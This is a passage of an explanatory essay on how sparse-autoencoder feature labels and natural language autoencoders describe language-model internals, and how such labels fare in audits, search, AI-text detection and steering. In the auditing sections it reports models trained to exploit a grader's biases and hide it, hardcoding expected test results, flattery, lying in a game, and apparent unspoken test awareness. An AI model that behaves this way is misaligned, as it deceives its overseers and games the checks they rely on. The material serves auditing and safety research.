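This complicates the comparison with code comments. When the shop's comment and code disagreed, one of them was wrong. Here, the feature labelled "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", but the network handles the word correctly, and the label describes the feature fairly apart from a gap the SAE introduced. Absorption may explain why researchers find some labels too broad. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it ignores cases in which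 several features share the absorbed information.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size might give a complete list of basic parts. When they doubled a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that fired on "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

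Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their features weren't basic, because they could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, and it approximated each direction as a sum of about four components. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by guessing. The components accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein feature distinctive may lie outside them. The researchers found no dictionary size that gave a complete set of basic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

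Some features are also near-duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more often had near-identical directions. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often made up 7.8% of the activation on an input. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, those ten are 0.1% of the total, so an average over all labels gives them 1/78 of the weight they have in the activations.

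### 101 features labelled "plural nouns"

Different features can also have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 70M that other researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features from many layers of the two models.

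McCann calculated how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits of information, which is like asking nine or ten yes-or-no questions. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average over all N features is

remaining bits = Σ (n / N) · log₂ n

with one term for each label. For "plural nouns", log₂ 101 is 6.66 and 101/722 is 0.14, so this label alone adds 0.93 bits. A label that only one feature has adds nothing. The total is 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader would need. Since 2^2.85 is about 7.2, a label typically leaves about seven candidates. This average covers a wide range, from the 129 features that have a label to themselves to the 101 that share "plural nouns".

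Detection scores can't reveal the problem because the judge uses one label to predict one feature, so "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for every one of the 101 features. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which compares each feature with others that fire on similar texts. Suppose one feature fires on plurals in algebra and its neighbour fires on plurals in news reports. The judge gets one text that fires only the first feature and one that fires only the neighbour, and has to pick the text that matches the first feature's label. The judge would be right about half the time if the label were "plural nouns", and nearly always if it were "plural nouns in algebra". The annotators had written "algebra contexts" in a note to one of these features, but a directory that shows only the label would omit it.

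McCann estimates that discrimination scoring would cost about 32 times as much as detection and hasn't tried it. The cheaper proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut the score for "plural nouns" from 0.95 to 0.009. This seems too crude. It lowers the score of an accurate label because the network has many similar features, and a tool could reduce the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for half of them.

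The figures come from one independent researcher and one collection of labels. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the collection probably has far more near-neighbours than a random sample of features would. McCann also reports 470 labelled features for one model and 277 for the other. These add up to 747, and the one duplicate McCann mentions doesn't account for the total of 722. People wrote these labels, which average three words. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but didn't test this. Longer machine-written labels might be identical less often but still fail to distinguish similar features.

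Some of the label sharing may be harmless. A network can carry the information that a noun is plural through many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer will find it again. Of the 106 labels that McCann found on more than one feature, 60 appeared in at least two layers.

Comments aren't unique either. A programmer could write "calculates a fee" above a hundred functions, but each function would still need its own name, because a second "delivery_fee" in the same Python file replaces the first. The name identifies the function and usually hints at its purpose. A feature is identified only by a number with no meaning, such as 6510.

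### Useful without being unique

Many researchers who doubt that SAEs find a network's true parts still use SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a practical way to divide up activations, and Leask and colleagues take a similar view. A feature's label may be accurate and useful even if another SAE has no matching feature. Similarly, "mostly student housing" may be true of a postal district, and useful to a shop that delivers leaflets there, even if another map divides the town differently.

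A label can help in the same way with finding texts about a subject or steering a model towards it. It is weaker evidence that a network lacks something. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption is a particular problem for anyone who needs a feature to track bias or deception reliably, because the feature may not activate when a narrower one carries the information.

Interventions can confirm some features individually. The result of Anthropic's swap from "Texas" to "California" didn't depend on average label scores or on whether another training run would have found the same features. A network with random weights couldn't have passed this test, because it gives no correct answer for the swap to change.

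But, as with "Texas", a successful intervention doesn't show that the tool drew the feature's boundaries in the right place. Nearly all of the effect of switching off feature 1085 came from one component of it. Chanin and colleagues could isolate that component only because they had trained a separate classifier on the first letters of words. The label "the word 'short'" was correct, but it left out that the feature also carried the word's first letter.

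## Can a model be trained to describe its own internal states?

Feature 1085 was hard to describe because an SAE had divided Gemma's activations into parts before anyone labelled them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns all of a layer's activations at one token into a few short paragraphs of English, without first dividing them into parts. The Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tried it on three Claude models.

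An NLA's writer is a modified copy of the model under study, so its descriptions might seem closer to an author's comments than an outside explainer model's labels do. Each description also covers one layer at a single point in a single text, whereas a label describes one part of the model across many texts.

### From activations to English and back

An NLA consists of two copies of the model. The *verbaliser* reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the list of activations, h, in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The *reconstructor* is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and produces its own list, ĥ. Training tries to reduce the squared distance between the two lists:

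L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that led to small errors more probable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the lists. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

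These formulas don't require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE had risen. They therefore gave both copies a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from the style it had learned.

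The verbaliser therefore learns to describe internal states from another model's guesses about texts. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Testing the descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they checked with other methods. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

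To find out whether Claude had planned the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, then added a scaled copy of the difference between the results to Claude's activations at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activations with the edited reconstruction, Claude's rhyme didn't change.

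Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activations in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Neither word names a number, so the descriptions had evidently identified something that influences the choice. This was a toy example, though, and the preference for even numbers didn't seem to recur when the researchers used Claude through its public interface.

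The descriptions also helped to explain a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

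In this case, a description helped to answer the question of origin, which labels based on texts and activations leave open. The description only gave the researchers a clue, and they found the cause in the training records.

### Invented details

The descriptions of the rabbit poem also quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that wasn't in the prompt. Such inventions, which researchers call confabulations, are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026, found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

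Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's processing this way. They also warn that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the activations don't contain.

Further training doesn't seem to solve the problem. For Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text failed to support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. (A true claim about the model's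 processing could also count as unsupported, because the check used only the text.)

Yet the descriptions contained a lot of information. A language model that read only these descriptions correctly answered simple questions about the original texts, such as what their topic or tense was, 79–86% of the time. It also picked the real continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

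Lek and colleagues think the problem comes partly from the training score, because the reconstructor makes only one guess per description. Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is still zero, so the best single guess is no better than before. The verbaliser gets no reward for this useful information. Lek and colleagues tried a different reward based on how well a description narrows down the possibilities. It kept most of the gains in usefulness, and unsupported claims grew less during training, but it still didn't directly reward truth.

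### Rebuilding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to rebuild a state and still misdescribe what the state does. They imagine a state described both as firing on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about words *identifies* the state, while the part about bad news *characterises* it.

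If the reconstructor needs only the words, deleting the clause about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to move ĥ. An intervention like the swap from "Texas" to "California" could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different changes in the model's output.

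An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports part of this argument. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false.

| Warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

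The second NLA rebuilt the activations almost as well with descriptions that were nearly all false. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even while it invented the rest. An NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims can also carry information if they vary consistently with the text. If the verbaliser wrote "cookery" for every text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to treat "cookery" as a sign of dogs.

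Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a code based on peculiar wording is unlikely. But these tests wouldn't expose the code in the dog example, because paraphrasing "cookery" as "recipes" would keep the same false meaning.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. This method picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is about one and a half standard errors above guessing with 35 comparisons. Denamganaï also had to assume that the autoencoder's original description was true,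 although it may have contained invented claims.

Both experiments concern claims about the text, which are the easiest to check. They show that good reconstruction is compatible with false claims, but they don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what a state does.

Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme. They take this as evidence that the words refer to a state that influences the output, but it comes from the steering experiment rather than the reconstruction score. They also acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated the score as proof. They worry mainly about cases in which nobody has a good independent check.

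One such case is whether Claude registers that it is being tested when it doesn't mention this in its answer. The NLA's descriptions referred to testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, these references became less frequent or did not increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of a test. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered that prompts were artificial would respond to the same changes. The experiments support the existence of some such state, but they don't support describing it as a belief.

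The proposed remedy is to print identifying and characterising clauses separately and to mark each characterising clause as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. Researchers could edit only the characterising clause and run both versions through the reconstructor. If ĥ doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause. If ĥ changes, they can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts. This seems reasonable to ask, since the rabbit experiment already used the same procedure.

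### Labels for single features

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual SAE features. It takes the direction that a feature writes to the residual stream and adds it to a language model's activations while the model reads a prompt ending in "The target concept is:". The model's later layers, trained for this task, complete the sentence with a label. The model gets no example texts, so labelling a new feature doesn't require searching a large collection for them.

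The training data came from Neuronpedia, whose labels an explainer model had written from the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Meng and colleagues first checked 200 features of one SAE for Gemma-3-27B by hand. For 155 of them, the examples shared no clear pattern. The labels were accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The researchers then used a language model to select features with consistent examples and a specific label that fitted at least seven of eight examples. The largest training set contained 48,000 features.

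To test the best version, a judge model compared its labels with Neuronpedia's on features outside the training set:

| Test features | Labels that agreed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 that passed the training filter | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that passed a stricter filter | 56.1% |
| 200 that passed the stricter filter, from the start of the dictionary | 80.5% |

Without the training, the same model agreed with Neuronpedia at most 2.5% of the time. In a much later layer, the trained model's agreement on the two larger sets was only about 25%. The judge also accepted labels that were broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, so "nouns" would count as agreeing with "plural nouns". The tests covered only features that had passed the filter, and most of the features in the hand check would presumably have failed it.

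The researchers point out that agreement with Neuronpedia isn't the same as accuracy. In one case they selected, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label was "forever". The token that activated the feature most strongly was always "forever", so the new label was probably better.

Meng and colleagues trained their model to reproduce labels that only describe what a feature's examples have in common, although they present their method as a way past such labels. For the feature that fires on business competition and promotes "war", the training target would be something like "business competition", even though the model receives the direction that promotes "war". The model has learned something about how directions relate to meanings, since it produced "river overflow" when given the sum of the directions for river names and for overflowing. Still, the method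 is mainly a more efficient way to predict what an explainer would have written, including the explainer's mistakes.

### Whose account is it?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The verbaliser that writes this text is a copy of Claude that the researchers retrained to help a reconstructor, so the subtitle doesn't mean that Claude explains its own workings in the way that the web shop's programmer could explain the delivery function. Starting from the same weights probably helps the copy to interpret the activations, but gives it no information about why the weights have their values.

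Gradient descent set those values, so Claude didn't choose them either, and a copy of the weights contains no record of what each update was for. If the verbaliser explained why Claude has a certain state, it would be reconstructing a history, like a programmer documenting a stranger's code.

People also give confident explanations after the fact. Šekrst and Geld recall an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. A programmer could likewise misremember why she wrote a line of code, but she did make a decision, whereas nobody made such a decision about a neuron.

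Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with an intended motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit an automated grader's biases and to hide this. An AI auditor with an NLA could discover the motive without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on documents about those biases, so it might have relied partly on that training and not only on the activations. The intention was also the researchers' own, and it concerned the model's behaviour rather than any single part.

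An NLA comes closest to recording an intention when it describes a plan for a particular answer. If the description at the line break is accurate, something in Claude specified the rhyme before Claude wrote the line, and helped determine how the line ended. If the line had ended in "carrot", a reader could have noticed that it didn't match the description, as with the shop's comment and code. The plan would be like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, and the NLA's description like a detective's copy of that list, which may contain mistakes. But the plan covers only how one line of verse should end, so even a perfect copy wouldn't tell a reader what any of the neurons involved are for.

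## What happens when people rely on labels?

People already use labels to audit models, search collections of text and change what a model writes, even though a label can't fully describe what a part of the model is for. Programmers have relied on comments and names in code for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

### Wrong comments and misleading names

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) built a tool, *iComment*, that turned comments into rules and checked whether the code followed them. In an operating system, for example, a programmer may write in a comment that any code calling a function must already hold a certain lock, which stops two processes from changing the same data at once. The tool extracted 1,832 rules from four large programs, including Linux, and found 60 places where the comment and the code disagreed. The researchers classed 33 of these as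 bugs in the code and 27 as bad comments, which can lead to bugs later if programmers believe them.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to work out what six pieces of production code did. Some of the code kept its original variable names, and the rest had single letters instead. For three of the six pieces, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to poor and even misleading names. Nine participants are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the result suggests that a bad name can be no more helpful than a single letter.

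This second result probably carries over to networks. A label could help a reader no more than the feature's number would, and researchers can find out only by comparing readers with and without the label. The iComment result carries over much less well. The tool could find 33 bugs because the comments recorded design intent, which labels don't. If a similar tool for labels found 60 mismatches, it would have to treat all 60 as errors in the labels.

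### Looking for a hidden objective

The best-known test of labels in an investigation used the model mentioned earlier, which researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's biases and to hide this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them its objective. Three teams succeeded, using between them SAE features, techniques for getting the model to reveal what it had learned, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

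The successful teams got ideas about what to look for from the labels, but the exercise can't show how much the labels helped, because those teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the grader's biases. The team without labels didn't have the training data either.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to compare tools one at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained away most of the models' confessions to these behaviours. The agent, a small Claude model, could chat with each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

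For the SAE tool, the researchers ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. They then removed the tokens whose features had no common theme, because the full lists were too long and noisy for the agent to use.

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The SAE tool made little difference on any type of model. The best tool used a second language model to write many different openings for the tested model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the tested model's internals.

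Labels did help in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, where labels about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But two tools that used only the model's text found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts, and a tool that describes activations in English, much as an NLA does, found it in 14 of 16.

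In another case, the labels were relevant but the agent still failed. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. One of the labels was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave the model a problem that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it's easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. A label about programming problems narrows the search, but the investigator still has to guess what the model does wrong with them.

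A more capable agent or an experienced person might do more with the same labels. The results may also make auditing look easier than it is, because the researchers deliberately trained in one narrow behaviour at a time, and such training tends to leave clear traces.

### Searching texts and explaining decisions

Labels have been more useful for studying texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran documents through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features fired on each one. The documents could come from any source, including other models. To compare two collections, they counted how often each feature fired in each collection, then looked at the labels of the features that differed most.

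The researchers compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models, and the labels suggested that Grok-4 was more likely to point out ambiguities in a question. A judge model then checked the answers and confirmed a difference of about 20 percentage points. Using language models for the whole comparison cost two to eight times as much. The researchers also searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that it had learned to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers from mathematics prompts in a particular format.

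Wrong labels did limited damage here because of how Jiang and colleagues used them. They chose which features to examine by firing counts, so a feature with a bad label could still reach the top of the list. They wrote new labels for the top 200 features and treated these labels only as suggestions to check against the texts. But in their search tool, a user types in a property and the tool uses the features whose labels match it. The search therefore misses relevant features with wrong labels, and the user cannot tell from the results that they are missing.

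Labels can also help people question an automated decision. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built detectors for machine-written text that base their verdicts only on features whose labels pass a score threshold. One detector distinguished human reviews of scientific papers from reviews by GPT-4o almost perfectly. The researchers suspected that the task was too easy, and the labels supported this:

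| Label | Human reviews in which it fired | Machine-written reviews in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| "double colons following bolded markdown section headers" | 11 | 54,293 |
| "activates on the word 'potential'" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "the word see used as a directive" (shortened) | 42,744 | 755 |

The first two features push the verdict towards "machine" and the third pushes it towards "human". The labels let a reviewer accused of using AI do more than deny it. She can object that the detector counted the word "potential" against her, even though people wrote about one in seven of the reviews in which that feature fired. Removing the feature divided the odds of a "machine" verdict by about 1.7 on average (e^0.515).

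Dugan and colleagues tested whether the labels described what the detectors used. They gave a language model a text and one label, and asked it to rewrite the text to remove only what the label described. If the label is right, the detector's output should change by about as much as the feature contributed to it. For the reviews, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the detector. For a more varied collection of texts, it was 0.36 to 0.62. The test is demanding because the label was the only information the language model had about the feature, but rewriting a text usually changes other things too.

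The researchers also had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns, as an informal check. About half of the patterns matched the features' behaviour almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. If a decision about a person relied on a feature labelled "the word 'potential'" that actually fired only on "potential limitations", the reviewer could waste her appeal defending the wrong phrase.

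### Choosing a feature by its label

Someone who wants to detect or promote a concept can search a directory for a matching label and use its feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 500 labels from Neuronpedia for each of four layers in two Gemma models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained the labelled concept, and near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

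For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. A judge gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero for any of them makes the score zero.

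| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by testing it on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

*Difference in means* is a simple method that averages the model's activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). The method needed only 144 example texts and no SAE, yet it beat the labelled features at both tasks.

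The last two rows of the table are the most informative about labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated their example texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs usually contained a feature suitable for detection, but choosing by label led to a different one. Some of the improvement may come from quirks in the way GPT-4o-mini writes, since counting words did almost as well. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to Neuronpedia's labels, which they found too focused on individual words.

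Better selection didn't improve steering. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the inputs that activate a feature can differ from the outputs it promotes.

In *Steering LLMs?*, a "partial rebuttal", Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that SAE features can steer well if people label them differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with subjects such as "baseball". For every feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature fired and looked for a matching tag. They discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as a prompt.

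In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen dispute AxBench's conclusion about SAEs more than its conclusion about labels. When they tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were much like the original ones. They had also kept only their best matches, whereas AxBench sampled labels from the directory as a user might come across them. Features that passed their selection steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from choosing better features rather than better wording. Someone who wants a baseball feature can therefore probably find a good one by testing candidates on tagged posts, but the first search result for "baseball" isn't a reliable choice.

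The risk is greater when the label is for something a user wants to prevent. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a party game in which the player with a secret role does best by denying it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 features related to deception up or down, but this did not stop the model from lying, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas.

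DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying depends on many parts that no single feature captures. The labels may also have accurately described the texts the explainer received. Passages about betrayal contain words such as "deceived" and "traitor", but a lie such as "I am a Snail" (the name of one team in a version of the game) contains no such words. A feature that fires on writing about deception can miss a deceptive statement, so it would make a poor lie detector even if its label had a perfect detection score.

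These results are preliminary, because the group ran 2 to 30 trials per model and bluffing in a game may work differently inside a model than misleading a user who wants the truth. But a company that used the feature labeled "deception and manipulation" as an alarm would be relying on a label that nobody had tested on actual lies.

### Do readers check the examples?

Directories such as Neuronpedia print a feature's strongest examples next to its label, so a careful reader can compare the two. There is very little research on whether readers do this, or on which they believe when the two disagree. *Beyond Top Activations* used crowd workers to judge whether labels fitted images, which tested the labels rather than the workers' trust in them. Jørgensen and Hansen's small trial with students didn't test trust in labels either, because it compared the students' ratings of steered texts with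 a judge model's.

The experiment on variable names would be a good model for a study of feature labels. Researchers could show every participant the same examples for a feature, along with either an accurate label, a plausible but wrong label, or only the feature's number, and ask them to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If participants with the wrong label did worse than those with only the number, the label would have distracted them from the examples.

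Two features in Llama 3.1 8B show how easily a label could mislead people. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and another labelled "references to coffee". The first fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a text related to coffee. When the researchers increased this feature's activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of naming a margarita. The second feature fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin".

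A user who searches for "coffee" has no reason to prefer one label to the other. The strongest examples for the second feature probably all contain the word "coffee", in which case reading them wouldn't help either. Ronge and colleagues found other accurate labels, such as one for expressions of regret and sadness, but they also found a feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that fired on a photographer's exposure settings. They chose their cases by hand, so the study doesn't measure how common such mistakes are.

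### A record for one feature

A directory could prevent some of these mistakes by publishing more than a label. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that presents each feature through its description, examples of its activations, evidence from its decoder and the results of interventions. For the "coffin" feature, which is number 30028 in layer 29, a fuller record based on what Ronge and colleagues reported would look like this:

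| Entry | What is known | Error the entry can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "references to coffee", written by the language model o4-mini | None alone; this is the claim to test |
| Exceptions | Fires on "coffin" | Omission: the feature fires on texts the label doesn't cover |
| Range of activation | Not reported | A second behaviour among the weaker activations |
| Test set | A short sample text in English | Failure in other languages or kinds of writing |
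| Score against near misses | Not measured | Overreach: the label covers texts on which the feature stays inactive |
| Intervention | With the feature suppressed, a sentence about a funeral has "casket" instead of "coffin" | A label that fits the texts but not the effect |
| Version and date | Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE from the Llama Scope collection; January 2026 | A label that someone applies to a different model or SAE |

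If the feature had represented the idea of a burial box, suppressing it should have removed the box from the sentence. The sentence still mentioned the box and only the word for it changed, which fits the label "words that begin with 'coff'" better than "references to coffee" or "funerals". But this was a single prompt, and a good record would also include how many others the researchers tried.

Readers can see from the blank entries what not to assume. To fill in the near-miss score, a researcher could collect 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 about espresso or cappuccino that don't. If 10 of the activating passages are about coffins, a judge using the label "references to coffee" might correctly accept the other 40 but also wrongly accept 45 of the near misses, and so be right about only 45 of the 100 passages. With the label "words that begin with 'coff'", the judge should get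 nearly all of them right, and that label could replace the old one in the directory.

The date matters because labels, like code comments, can become outdated. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) studied outdated comments in the histories of 1,500 Java projects, where developers sometimes repaired them. A label may become outdated when the model is trained further. A developer who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the old SAE will still find the same label for feature 30028, but should repeat the coffin test before using it.
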